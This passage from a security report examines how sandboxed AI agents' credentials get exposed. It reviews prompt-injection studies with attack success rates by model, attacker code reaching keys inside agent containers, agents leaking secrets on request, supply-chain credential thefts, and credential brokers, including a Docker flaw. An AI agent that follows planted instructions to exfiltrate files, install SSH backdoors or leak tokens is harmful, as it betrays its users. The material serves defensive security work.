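When an agent's harness runs inside the sandbox and the agent has no other accounts, the model key is its only secret. Its allowlist might contain only the model provider. This looks secure, because the key can be sent only to the company that issued it.

The attack on Cowork shows why it may not be enough to limit the sandbox's network access to the model provider, which it has to reach. If the provider accepts file uploads at the same address, attacker code can put the model key in a file and upload it with the attacker's own key. A check like Anthropic's would block the upload, but the code could still use the model key from inside the sandbox to run up charges or read files stored in the same workspace.

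The loss is easier to limit here than in the invoice agent's case. If the key belongs to a workspace with no other files and a low spending limit, the attacker can do little more than waste some money and interrupt the agent's work.

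## What experiments and recorded thefts show

Several research teams have tested parts of this argument. Some plant instructions where an agent will read them and count how often it follows them. Others start with attacker code already running and look for the secrets it can reach. Criminals have also stolen thousands of credentials from developers' computers, where keys are stored in files much as they are in a sandbox.

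### Planted text that asks for a file

*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested computer-use agents on a setup much like the invoice agent's. The Ohio State University team gave each agent a Linux desktop in a virtual machine and access to copies of three websites: a file-sharing service, a forum like Reddit and a chat service like Slack.

The user always gave the agent an ordinary task. In one, the agent had to ask an IT specialist on the chat service how to make Vim the default text editor, and then set it up. The attacker could write only where any user of the site could, such as in a forum comment, a chat message or a shared document. In the planted text, the attacker called the message important, told the agent to do something harmful first, and claimed that the user's task depended on doing so. The correct instructions for the task came next, so an agent that obeyed the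 attacker could still finish the task.

The researchers combined 9 ordinary tasks with 24 harmful ones, each in four wordings, to make 864 tests. In five of the harmful tasks, the agent had to find a file on the desktop and send it to the attacker through the website. The others involved deleting or changing files, or disrupting the machine. Most tests began with the planted text already on the screen, because some agents navigated too poorly to reach it. Each agent had 10 steps and three tries, and an attack counted as successful if it worked in at least one try. A script checked whether the harm had happened, and GPT-4o judged whether the agent had tried to cause it.

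No agent managed to send a file through the forum or the file-sharing service, but many tried:

| Agent | Tried, file-sharing service | Tried, forum | Tried, chat | Succeeded, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 88% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43% | 50% | 97% | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 53% | 72% | 97% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50% | 45% | 88% | 33% |
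| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 50% | 53% | 82% | 27% |
| Operator, with every prompt approved | 49% | 22% | 73% | 22% |
| Operator | 20% | 8% | 8% | 3% |

Operator, an early computer-use agent from OpenAI, asked the user before critical actions and stopped when it suspected an injection. The researchers also tested it with a simulated user who approved everything. Each percentage is based on about 60 tests, so Operator's 3% means two successful attacks.

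The zeros on two of the websites are weak evidence of safety, because Liao and colleagues attribute them mainly to a lack of skill. The agent had to open the file, copy its contents and post or upload them within 10 steps. Sending a chat message takes less work and is a natural thing to do in a chat app. The attacks were unreliable even there, though an attacker may need only one success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet leaked the file on all three tries in 8% of the chat tests, and no other agent did so in more than 2%.

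The files also differed from the secrets an agent's sandbox usually holds. Four were personal documents with names like account.md and contacts.csv. The fifth was the list of public SSH keys that the machine accepts, which a thief could not use to log in anywhere. No test had an API key, a session cookie or a saved password as its target.

Another harmful task, closer to the thefts described earlier, required the agent to add the attacker's SSH key to the machine's list of authorized keys, the kind of backdoor NIST warns about. The researchers classed this as an attack on system integrity, and 90–95% of the attacks in that category succeeded against GPT-4o. They had also put the administrator password in the prompt for GPT-4o and the ordinary versions of Claude, so a separate user account would have protected little.

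### Newer models on the hardest tests

Newer models have replaced all the agents in that table. Liao and colleagues later ran 50 of the tests on several of the replacements, this time starting from the beginning of the task and allowing 50 steps. The attacks succeeded 50% of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 60% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 83% against Claude Opus 4.5.

The researchers read each run to find out why the rate rose. Claude 3.7 Sonnet never found the page with the planted text in 15 of its 50 runs, and it tried but failed to complete the attack in another 7. With Opus 4.5, which was better at computer tasks, including those the attacker set, those numbers fell to 2 and 1.

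Claude Opus 4.6 brought the attack success rate back down to 50%. In 25 of 50 runs, it recognized the planted text as an attack and carried on with the user's task. In the other 25, it did what the attacker wanted. The agent's clumsiness no longer gave any protection, so the outcome depended entirely on whether the model noticed the attack.

These rates are not typical, because the researchers chose the 50 tests in which attacks had worked best on the earlier agents. The rates also combine all kinds of harm. Sending a file had been among the least successful attacks, so it probably accounts for few of the 50. The results are better evidence of a conflict between skill and caution than of how often a current agent would give away a secret.

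A user might not notice such an attack. In the full-length runs with Operator and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent also finished the user's task whenever the attack succeeded.

Operator's checks stopped 33 of the 50 attacks. The success rate was 10% with the checks and 42% with the user who approved everything. Real users fall somewhere between the two, perhaps closer to the second. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of its permission requests, and paid less attention to each one the more they saw.

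Liao and colleagues had less success with defenses added from outside. One detector flagged none of the 50 pages with planted text, and the best flagged 30%. Having the agent report the instructions it found and leave the user to carry them out worked much better, but an agent used this way can't do unattended work such as filing invoices overnight. In a separate set of tests, this approach cut the attack success rate to below 2% for five of the seven agents, although 37% of the attacks on GPT-4o still succeeded.

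### The rates that Anthropic reports

Anthropic's figures, mentioned earlier, are far lower. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, the rates for Claude Opus 4.7 were about 0.1% for a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. In an adaptive attack, the attacker changes the text after seeing what failed. Someone who emails invoices to a company gets little of that feedback, but could test the text on their own account with the same model.

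This does not contradict the Ohio State results. The two sets of numbers can't be compared directly because the models and attacks were different, and Liao and colleagues had picked tests where attacks worked.

Resistance to prompt injection has continued to improve since Opus 4.7. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark of this resistance, but it scored between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, on tests of computer-use safety. Digital Applied (2026), summarizing the technical document that Anthropic published with Mythos 5 and its sister model Fable 5, reports that adaptive attacks in coding scenarios succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario.

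The next version, 5.1, was even better at resisting planted instructions, according to the commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its replacement on November 9. For a developer choosing a model today, all the rates above are therefore slightly out of date and probably a little pessimistic. The coding figures are also a weak guide to how an agent that works from screenshots would do. The 129 browser scenarios in which Opus 5 resisted every attack are closer to that job.

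In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, Claude sent out an employee's AWS credentials in 24 of 25 runs (96%). The employee had been tricked into giving Claude the instruction, so the result doesn't measure resistance to instructions in web pages or documents. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

All 25 runs also used the same prompt, so the exercise shows that one well-written prompt worked reliably, but not how many others like it would. The commentary on version 5.1 describes a related weakness in Mythos 5.1, which was too willing to accept claims of authorization it could not check.

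After the exercise, the researchers posted the working prompt in Anthropic's internal Slack for discussion, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The team then added a unique string to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked it up.

### What attacker code found in twelve hacking agents

An injection rate measures how often attacker code might run, but not what it would have access to. In *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026) examined that access in 12 open-source agents for penetration testing, which is breaking into a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. These agents type commands instead of operating a desktop, but like computer-use agents, they have a harness and a place where their commands run, usually a Docker container.

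The researchers, most of them at the security company Cracken, played the owner of a machine that the agent was supposed to break into. They wanted to turn the agent against the person running it, so they left bait on the machine, such as encrypted password files, the tool for opening them and a log that seemed to reveal the master password by accident. Nothing told the agent to run the tool; it only had to conclude that this was the obvious next step.

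Many agents examined the tool first and found no malicious code. It contained none, but it had a programming flaw that one of the password files exploited. The researchers rebuilt 10 of the agents in a common test program and tried three baits on them with six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The hidden commands executed in 97.8% of the 180 runs. In the rest, the model had refused to do any penetration testing.

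That rate would be a large overestimate for an office agent, because an agent that processes invoices has little reason to download and run unfamiliar programs, as a hacking agent does. Still, the attack contained no planted instructions for a detector to find, so a low attack success rate on injection benchmarks does not show that an agent would resist this kind of trick.

With every optional protection turned on, Pasquini and colleagues could still reach secrets in 11 of the 12 agents once their code was running. Three of the 11 had no sandbox, so the code ran directly on the user's computer. Eight of the nine agents with a sandbox exposed secrets, including the keys for calling the model.

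Seven of those eight cases are weaker evidence for the argument about isolation, because the researchers also found a way to get from the sandbox to the host. Scanning tools need low-level network access, so developers had given the containers extra privileges. Some had even connected a container to Docker's control interface, through which a program can start new containers on the host. A desktop agent seldom needs such access, so escapes from its sandbox should be rarer.

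The eighth agent, Artemis, shows most clearly that isolating an agent doesn't necessarily protect the secrets in its sandbox. The researchers found no reliable way out of the sandbox, but code running inside it could still take the model keys.

Pasquini and colleagues trace most of the exposed keys to many developers putting the harness and the agent's commands in the same container. The commands did not need any of the keys. Computer-use agents often have the same layout, as Anthropic's 2024 demo did, so this finding probably applies to them better than the findings about escapes do.

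Separate containers did not always help. An agent called RedAmon ran its harness and its commands in different containers, but both had the same internal key in an environment variable. Code in the sandbox could use that key to get past the login of RedAmon's web application and read every user's saved conversations, including any passwords typed into the chat. STRIX was the only one of the 12 in which the researchers found no reliable route to secrets.

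### Asking an agent for its secrets

Pirch and colleagues tried a more direct attack, in which they put a secret in a file in the user's home folder and asked the agent, over a chat app, to fetch it. Like their request for environment variables described earlier, this worked on OpenClaw and failed on IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw.

The researchers used Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. To find out how much the choice of model mattered, they repeated the tests on OpenClaw and IronClaw with three others. IronClaw kept both secrets with every model. OpenClaw's results varied:

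| Model running OpenClaw | Secret in an environment variable | Secret in a file |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Leaked | Leaked |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kept | Leaked |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Leaked | Kept |
| GPT-5.5 | Kept | Kept |

The two Gemini rows show no obvious pattern, and a developer would have had trouble predicting them. Pirch and colleagues did not adapt their requests to each model, so an attacker who did might get more. GPT-5.5 also did not always refuse at the start. In another test, on IronClaw, it read a different user's secret and then blacked it out in its reply, a step that attacker code would have skipped.

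All four agents did badly on the other test when they ran on Qwen3.5. One user told the agent a secret, and the agent revealed it when a second user asked. NemoClaw's container did not prevent the leak because the secret was already inside it with the agent.

### Credentials stolen from developers

Ganesan lists five incidents from 2025 and 2026 that involved coding agents or developers' credentials, and two of them are large criminal campaigns.

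In 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software. The malware collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines where developers had installed one of these versions. The tokens and keys were in files that any program the developer ran could read, so the malware did not need to break any protection. If the developer had installed a command-line AI tool, the malware also started it and had it search for secrets.

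Shai-Hulud, a worm that first appeared the same year, stole tokens for GitHub and for npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. If the victim maintained packages, the worm used the npm token to publish infected versions, and anyone who installed those could become the next victim. The tokens worked from any machine and lasted a long time, so the attackers could use them without returning to the victim's computer. A 2026 report by Elastic Security Labs, which Ganesan cites, describes a later wave that hit more than 400 packages.

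An agent that installs packages could bring the same malware into its sandbox, where the malware would find the agent's keys in the same kinds of files. The sandbox would at least limit the theft to keys that someone has put there, whereas a developer's laptop may hold years of accumulated keys.

A sandbox would help less against malicious code in the harness, such as the poisoned version of the LiteLLM library mentioned earlier. Three of the 12 hacking agents, including STRIX, are built on LiteLLM. A malicious copy would run inside the harness, where the model key is kept, no matter how well the developer had separated the harness from the agent's commands.

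### Attacks that researchers have demonstrated

The other incidents on Ganesan's list appear to be weaknesses that security researchers found and published. They show that an attack is possible, but not whether criminals have used it.

The 2026 attacks known as Comment and Control come closest to an attack on an agent in a disposable sandbox. They targeted coding agents on build servers, which are machines that test and package code automatically, often in a fresh virtual machine for each job. An outsider put instructions in the title of a proposed change to a project. Several agents followed them and leaked the project's secrets through the service that hosted the code, which the agents had to be able to reach. The files that left Claude Cowork took a similar route.

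Researchers at Invariant Labs had used GitHub in much the same way in 2025, planting instructions in a bug report on a public project. An agent that read the report opened its user's private projects and published their contents in a public one. The agent's token covered every project the user could open, so the researchers only had to get the agent to use it and did not need to steal a credential.

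In a third group of attacks, branch names with hidden commands caused coding agents to leak their tokens, and project settings files bypassed the prompt for users to confirm that they trust the project. Ganesan points out that the safeguards in these cases ran inside the agent, where the content it was reading could disable them.

### What counts of leaked secrets measure

People also publish their own secrets by mistake. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked credentials, found 28.65 million new ones on public GitHub pages in 2025, according to Ganesan. Leaks of keys for AI services rose by 81%. Settings files for the Model Context Protocol contained 24,008 secrets, and 2,117 of them were valid.

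These numbers show that developers who work with agents are often careless with keys. They don't measure how many keys were misused, and they don't directly apply to sandboxes, because a secret inside a sandbox is not on a public page. Part of the increase may also come from more people using AI services. The counts suggest that a thief looking for a model key has easier places to search than a stranger's virtual machine.

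### What nobody has measured

None of the five incidents on Ganesan's list is a theft from a computer-use agent on a sandboxed desktop. The criminal campaigns targeted developers, and the demonstrations used coding agents. The absence of such thefts from the list is only weak evidence that they don't happen, because Ganesan was looking specifically for cases involving coding agents or developers' credentials.

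A theft of this kind could also be hard to recognize. The team with the $82,000 Gemini bill never learned how its key leaked. If a key leaks from a single-task sandbox, the company will probably have deleted the machine, along with any trace of the attacker's program, long before the bill arrives. Security software on the host may not have detected the theft either.

The experiments have a similar gap, because none of them tried to steal credentials from an agent's desktop. Liao and colleagues used realistic desktops and planted text, but the files they tried to steal were not credentials. Pasquini and colleagues took real kinds of keys, but from agents that have no desktop and that run unfamiliar programs as part of their work. Johann Rehberger got Claude to run his program on a desktop in 2024 but stopped before looking for secrets. A much more direct test would put a working model key,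 a browser session and an SSH key on a current agent's desktop and count how often planted text led to their loss.

Such an experiment would mostly measure how often an attack gets started, because what the attacker's code can reach afterwards does not depend on the model. Any one malicious document probably has well under a 1% chance of succeeding against an agent with a recent model.

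## Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

Even a careful model may occasionally run an attacker's code, so developers should also limit what that code can find. One way is to keep only a placeholder in the sandbox and use a credential broker, a service outside the sandbox that replaces the placeholder with the real credential in approved requests.

### How a request passes through a broker

Suppose the invoice agent's harness stays in its virtual machine and the company uses Docker Sandboxes, whose broker is a proxy on the host. Going by Docker's description, a call to Claude would work roughly like this:

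1. The harness looks for the API key in its environment and finds the placeholder `proxy-managed`. It puts this in a header, one of the labeled lines at the top of a web request.
2. The request leaves the virtual machine through the proxy, which decrypts it.
3. The proxy checks the destination. If the request is going to Anthropic's API, the proxy looks up the company's Anthropic key on the host.
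4. The proxy overwrites the placeholder with the real key, encrypts the request again and forwards it.
5. Anthropic's reply comes back to the harness through the proxy.

Only one line of the request changes:

| Stage | Header |
|---|---|
| Leaving the sandbox | `x-api-key: proxy-managed` |
| Arriving at Anthropic | `x-api-key: sk-ant-` and the rest of the real key |

If the fake viewer reads the harness's environment, it finds only the placeholder. Sending the placeholder to the attacker's server doesn't expose the real key, because the proxy should add that key only to requests for approved addresses.

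The harness usually needs no changes, since it treats the placeholder like any other key. Some programs won't start without a credential, so the placeholder also has to be one they accept. *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* (2026) describes a Google-hosted agent that sets GitHub's token variable to "dummy" so that GitHub's command-line tool will run. A proxy replaces the dummy with the real token. Other programs check a key's format, so Docker lets developers choose a placeholder that matches it.

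### Why the sandbox has to trust the proxy's certificate

Encryption normally prevents anyone between a program and a website from reading or changing a request. When a program connects, the website sends a certificate that links the site's address to a cryptographic key and is signed by an authority the program trusts. The proxy can't use Anthropic's certificate because it doesn't have the matching private key. Instead, it makes its own certificate for Anthropic's address and signs it with its own authority. Programs in the sandbox will reject this certificate unless the developer or the sandbox provider has told them to trust that authority.

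The company Pluto Security saw such a certificate when it examined the sandboxes of Anthropic's Managed Agents service in April 2026. The certificate authority (CA) that signed it had "TLS Inspection CA" in its name, where TLS is the standard encryption for web traffic.

Whoever runs the proxy can read the traffic it decrypts. This matters little if the proxy is on the company's own host, but if the sandbox is a hosted service, the provider could read the company's webmail as the agent loads it. The certificate authority's private key also has to stay outside the sandbox. Attacker code that obtained the key could create certificates for any website, and other programs in the sandbox would accept them.

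Some programs need extra setup to work through a proxy that presents its own certificate, because they keep their own list of trusted certificate authorities. A few accept only their maker's certificate and won't work through the proxy at all.

### Where four products keep the key

Docker normally keeps keys in the host's keychain. On a Linux host without one, it saves them in a file, and any program that can read the file can use the keys. The host then needs its own protection because it holds the keys for every sandbox on it.

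E2B, which rents out sandboxes for agents, stores secrets in the developer's account. According to E2B's *Injecting secrets into requests*, the developer writes a network rule for a destination, such as the payment company Stripe's API, and names the secret that the proxy should put in the header. If the proxy can't find the secret, perhaps because the developer misspelled its name, it removes the header and forwards the rest of the request. The developer sees a login error from Stripe, which may be confusing but doesn't expose anything.

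Vercel uses a similar rule, but the developer's program supplies the key when it creates the sandbox. A firewall outside the virtual machine adds the key to matching requests. The developer can change the rules while the sandbox is running. For example, they can use a GitHub token to download a private project, then withdraw the token before running untrusted code.

NVIDIA's OpenShell keeps the model key in a gateway outside the sandbox. NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime prevents AI agents from stealing API keys* (2026) explains that the agent sends its model requests to `inference.local`, where a router removes any credential the agent supplied and adds the real one. This covers only calls to the model; according to NVIDIA, OpenShell puts credentials for services such as GitHub and GitLab in the sandbox as environment variables. Code in the sandbox can read these credentials, although OpenShell's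 network rules make them harder to send out by specifying which program may contact each address.

| Product | Where the real key is | When the proxy adds it | What code in the sandbox can still read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | Keychain or protected file on the host | Encrypted request to an approved address | Placeholders, and real login tokens if the agent's configuration allows them in |
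| E2B | E2B's secret store | Encrypted request to an address with a rule | Any secret the developer puts in an ordinary variable or file |
| Vercel Sandbox | Firewall settings outside the virtual machine | Encrypted request to a matching address | Any secret the developer puts in an ordinary variable or file |
| NVIDIA OpenShell | Gateway outside the sandbox | Model request sent to `inference.local` | Credentials for other services |

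With E2B and Vercel, the program doesn't have to send a placeholder, because the proxy adds the header to every matching request. The developer therefore has to choose addresses carefully. Vercel accepts patterns such as `*.github.com`, which are safe only if the developer trusts every server they cover.

All four products replace a credential that the sandbox supplies, at least on the requests they handle. This could have helped against the attack on Claude Cowork, in which the attacker used their own API key to upload files. If a proxy had replaced that key with the user's, the files would have gone to the user's account. An attacker might still get around this if the service also accepts a key in a header that the proxy doesn't replace.

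### When a vault delivers the secret to the sandbox

Many vaults, or secrets managers, deliver the secret itself to the sandbox instead of acting as a broker. OpenAI warns that the agent's code can then read the secret.

OpenAI advises routing requests through a broker where possible. In its example, tools in the sandbox send requests to an outside proxy, which adds credentials with limited permissions for approved destinations. Developers have to set up this proxy themselves, and the restricted key that connects the sandbox to OpenAI remains readable inside.

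Anthropic announced in *New in Claude Managed Agents* that its vaults could store environment variables. The variable in the sandbox contains only a placeholder, and Anthropic adds the real key at the network boundary. This differs from the practice OpenAI warns against, although product descriptions can make the two sound alike. A developer can tell which kind of vault they have by printing the variable from inside the sandbox.

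### Why Anthropic rebuilt Managed Agents

Before its 2026 redesign, Managed Agents ran Claude's code alongside credentials. Anthropic worried that an attacker who stole the tokens could start new sessions without the original session's restrictions and assign them work. It doubted that narrower permissions would be enough, so in the redesign it aimed to make the tokens unreachable from the sandbox.

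For most outside services, Anthropic keeps the user's tokens in a vault behind a proxy. When Claude calls a tool, such as one that reads a company's Slack messages, the request goes to this proxy with a token that identifies the session. The proxy finds the matching credential in the vault and contacts the service itself, so even the harness never receives the credential.

The other pattern is to bundle access with a resource. When the agent needs a code repository, Anthropic uses the repository's token to copy it into the sandbox before the agent starts. It also sets up the copy so that Git, the standard program for managing versions of code, can fetch and send changes without the agent handling the token.

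A coding agent may use both patterns in one task. *Managed Agents*, a reference guide apparently from Anthropic, describes an agent that edits the attached project and sends its changes through Git. The agent then uses a separate GitHub tool, whose credential is in the vault, to open a pull request asking the project's owners to accept the changes.

Anthropic later extended its vaults to command-line programs by using placeholders in environment variables. Most programs that send their key in a web request can work this way. When a developer replaces a key in the vault, running sessions use the new key on their next call.

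### What an outside test found in the sandbox

Pluto Security tested the service by having an agent explore its own sandbox. Pluto concluded that vault secrets never enter the sandbox and called this the platform's strongest security property. Ordinary environment variables, attached files and the agent's instructions were readable, so a developer who puts a key in any of those loses the vault's protection.

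The test also found a token for the network proxy, repeated across several environment variables. Any program could decode it and read the customer's organization number and the list of addresses the sandbox could contact. Pluto Security had approved only GitHub's API, but the list included six more addresses that Anthropic had added for its own systems. The token did not work from a different container, but attacker code could still use the list to choose where to try sending data.

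The researchers also tried to bypass the proxy and failed. When they removed the proxy settings, the sandbox could not look up domain names, and a firewall blocked direct connections. A broker doesn't need these restrictions to keep its keys secret, but they make it harder to send other data out of the sandbox.

Unrestricted settings could undo much of the vault's protection. Anthropic lets developers limit a vault credential to particular addresses or leave it unrestricted. If it is unrestricted, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key in requests to any address the sandbox may contact. Pluto Security found that new sandboxes could contact the whole internet by default. If both the credential and the sandbox's network access are unrestricted, an attacker's code could apparently send the placeholder to the attacker's server and have the proxy fill in the real key.

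### Whether code can read a repository token

Anthropic's first account of the redesign left some doubt about whether code in the sandbox could read repository tokens. Anthropic said the service uses the token to copy the project and then wires it into the "local git remote", the setting that tells Git where to send changes. Git normally keeps this setting in a plain text file inside the project, so any program in the sandbox could read the token if it were part of the address. *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, an April 2026 review, describes the token as embedded in that setting but also concludes that code in the sandbox can't reach any credentials. These two statements would be hard to reconcile if the setting contained the real token.

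According to the *Managed Agents* reference guide, the Git token never enters the container. An Anthropic-run proxy adds it to Git's requests after they leave the sandbox, so code inside can't read it.

Anthropic's current public documentation is less clear. *Accessing GitHub* says that the service uses the GitHub token to copy the repository and send changes, and that its API does not return the token in responses, but this doesn't necessarily keep the token from code in the sandbox. The page recommends giving the token as few permissions as possible.

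The token is therefore probably unreadable, but a developer who depends on this should test it. They could attach a private repository using a temporary token that can access nothing else, then search the project's Git settings and the sandbox's environment for the token.

According to Docker's documentation, Docker keeps the GitHub token outside the sandbox and adds it to requests from GitHub's command-line tool. To use private packages from GitHub, the developer has to set up a separate secret, because Docker's standard GitHub rule doesn't cover the address that hosts them.

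### Website logins, SSH and signed requests

Brokers work best when a program sends the same key in the same header every time. Website logins are harder to broker because the browser usually sends the password in the request body, after a person or agent types it into a form. Docker's current tool for custom secrets replaces placeholders only in headers.

Even if a broker filled in the password, the website would reply with a session cookie, which the browser would store in the sandbox. The broker could in principle keep the cookie and give the browser a placeholder, but it would then have to track every cookie the site created or changed, including any that scripts on the page needed to read. Few developers would want to maintain such a broker for a supplier's portal.

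Moving the browser out of the sandbox is often easier. Anthropic's Managed Agents can control hosted browsers from Browserbase and KERNEL, with the browser service's key kept in a vault. The cookies are then on the browser company's machine. But attacker code can also send commands to that browser, and it may be able to retrieve the cookies if it can use the browser's automation interface.

In November 2026, Docker also added an optional setting that lets Claude Code in a sandbox control Chrome on the host (Docker, 2026). The cookies stay on the host, but the agent can act in any logged-in account that Claude is permitted to use. An agent confined to its sandbox could not reach those accounts, so the setting seems unwise unless the user sets up a separate Chrome profile for the agent.

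SSH has no web header for a proxy to fill in, and each login depends on a signature made for that connection. Docker therefore forwards a signing agent, with the risks described earlier. For code repositories, developers can often avoid SSH because GitHub also accepts Git requests over the web. Anthropic's service requires web addresses for repositories and rejects SSH ones. That doesn't help the invoice agent, which uses SSH to copy files to an ordinary server.

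Replacing a placeholder with the real credential is also harder for many cloud services. A program with an AWS access key, for example, uses the secret part of the key to sign each request, rather than sending it. The program calculates the signature from the secret and details of the request, including the address, the time and usually a digest of the contents, and AWS repeats the calculation to check it. If the program signs with a placeholder, AWS will reject the request, and replacing the placeholder in the header won't correct the signature. The broker can replace the signature with one calculated from the real secret, but it needs software written for that cloud provider's rules.

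### Services that send the secret back

When the broker adds a real key to a request, the service's response may bring the key back into the sandbox. Some error messages include the headers of the failed request, and developers sometimes run test pages that return everything they receive.

When Docker has inserted a custom secret, its proxy searches the reply for that secret and masks it, even if the service has written it in one of three common encodings. If the proxy receives only part of a reply, or can't decode it, it returns an error instead. Masking can make a reply unreadable to the program that requested it.

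Docker warns that this filter cannot guarantee secrecy. It does not inspect WebSocket messages, which programs use for continuous two-way connections, and it can miss a secret that a service has split into pieces. Docker also applies it only to custom secrets, so developers need to choose approved addresses carefully even when they trust the company that owns them.

OAuth login creates the same problem by design, because the service has to send back a token. Docker's proxy normally keeps the token and gives the sandbox a placeholder. Whoever writes an agent's configuration can turn this off, and the real token then enters the sandbox.

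Keys have also reached Docker's sandboxes without passing through the broker. According to Docker's release notes (2026), the company introduced SSH connections from a developer's computer to its sandboxes on July 24. These connections could carry the developer's environment variables into the sandbox, including keys for Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub. Docker turned this off by default five days later. In August it fixed another leak, in which Claude's desktop app exposed login tokens inside the sandbox when it connected over SSH.

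### Requests that a broker still approves

A broker prevents attacker code from copying a key, but the code can still use the key through the broker. With Docker's GitHub setup, for example, a hijacked agent can open pull requests, file issues and write comments, because the proxy adds the real token to each request.

A proxy that decrypts requests can check their contents as well as their destination. NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent* shows an agent trying to add a file to a GitHub project. OpenShell's policy allows the agent to read from GitHub but not to write to it, so the proxy blocks the request. The policy stops an attacker's code from changing the project, but not from reading private source code and possibly sending it out through another approved service.

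The broker also has to determine whose credentials a session may use. *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?* describes two colleagues, Alice and Bob, who store their tokens for the note-taking service Notion in separate vaults. If Bob starts a session with Alice's vault, the agent can read and change her notes. Anthropic warns customers that anyone with API access to a workspace can use the credentials stored there. The review recommends letting only administrators use Anthropic's console and giving everyone else a separate page where they can register only their own logins.

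Docker makes a stored key available to every sandbox on the machine unless the developer assigns it to a specific one. This is convenient, but it may let a sandbox that only needs to read public websites use the company's GitHub account.

### The flaw that sent real keys to the wrong server

A broker can protect keys only if it correctly checks where each one may go. In Docker Sandboxes, that check failed for third-party kits between September and November 2026. A kit is a downloadable agent configuration that specifies which services the agent uses and which addresses should receive each key.

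Docker added an approval system in version 0.43.0, released on September 15. When a third-party kit required a key, Docker showed the developer which addresses would receive it, and the developer could accept or refuse. Docker saved the answer along with the addresses. But Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, discovered that the proxy never checked the saved addresses. It checked only that the developer had approved the service, then sent the key wherever the current version of the kit specified.

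The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API Keys* (2026) describes Kennedy's test, which used a dummy key and a server on Kennedy's own machine:

1. Kennedy approved a kit that could send an Anthropic key only to Anthropic's API.
2. Kennedy replaced the kit with a version that named the test server instead. The kit's download location stayed the same.
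3. The next time Docker created a sandbox with the kit, it did not ask for approval again.
4. The proxy sent the dummy key to the test server in readable form.

The approval remained in force after Kennedy deleted the sandbox. A changed kit could also add its own server to the outbound allowlist without a prompt, so the allowlist would not have blocked the theft. The log recorded an ordinary permitted connection and did not include the key.

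An attacker could have published a useful, harmless kit, waited for developers to approve it, and then changed one line in an update, all without breaking into the sandbox or the host. Thirteen built-in services, including Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub, shared the faulty code, although Kennedy tested only Anthropic. The Hacker News reported on December 1 that there were no known attacks.

The flaw, CVE-2026-136998, affects versions from 0.43.0 up to but not including 0.55.0, according to Docker's description in Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026). Docker fixed it in version 0.55.0, released on November 30, the same day Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* made the problem public. The proxy now enforces the approved addresses. Nobody has established whether Docker's cloud sandboxes, which store secrets separately, had the same flaw.

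Endor Labs rated the flaw 8.2 out of 10 and Docker rated it 5.6, but they used different versions of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual scale for such flaws. The 8.2 is a High score on version 3.1. Kennedy had first given the flaw 9.3, or Critical, but lowered the score because the attack depends on a file that the developer downloads. Docker used version 4.0, on which Kennedy scored the flaw 6.9. Both 5.6 and 6.9 count as Medium.

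The remaining difference is that Kennedy's score includes harm to the account behind the stolen key and Docker's doesn't. Kennedy's higher score seems more useful to a developer deciding how urgently to act, because the bills would go to that account and any stolen files would come from it.

SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) recommends upgrading immediately, reviewing past approvals and replacing keys after any suspicious activity. But a theft would have looked normal in the log, so anyone who ran a third-party kit on an affected version would be safer replacing the keys the kit could use, even if they have seen nothing suspicious.

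### What the invoice agent could do without

A broker could hold the invoice agent's model key with almost no other changes. The SSH key and the cloud key are harder to broker, but the agent doesn't need either. It could save the finished records in one folder, and a program on the company's server could collect them, copy them to the accounting server and archive the invoices. Anthropic's Managed Agents similarly collects files automatically from an output folder where the agent saves them. The company's program would have to treat the agent's files as untrusted, since attacker code could have changed them.

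The company could handle the webmail the same way. A program outside the virtual machine could download each morning's invoices and put them in the agent's folder. The agent would then need neither the webmail session nor the saved password, and the fake viewer could not email customers from the company's address.

If the supplier's portal works only through web pages, it has no such shortcut. Its session would have to stay in the agent's browser, but the saved password would not have to. The fake viewer could still use that session to place false orders. It could also run up charges by making model calls through the broker while the virtual machine was running.

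## Limiting what a stolen credential can do

Even with a broker and the other changes, the invoice agent's virtual machine would hold a session for the supplier's portal. Many companies will leave more in their sandboxes, because moving credentials out takes work. A company can still restrict what a credential permits, how long it works and which machine can use it, and it can cancel the credential after a theft.

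### Scope

A credential's scope is the set of actions and resources it permits. Narrowing the scope helps whether an attacker steals the credential or uses it from inside the sandbox, because the service refuses any request outside the scope, wherever it comes from. The attacker can still do anything the scope allows. If the invoice agent's webmail session could only read messages, the maker of the fake viewer could not email customers but could still read the company's correspondence.

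The general rule is least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975: each program should have only the access its job requires. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) connects this rule with the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone who lacks access to a resource tricks a program that has it, as when an attacker hijacks an agent.

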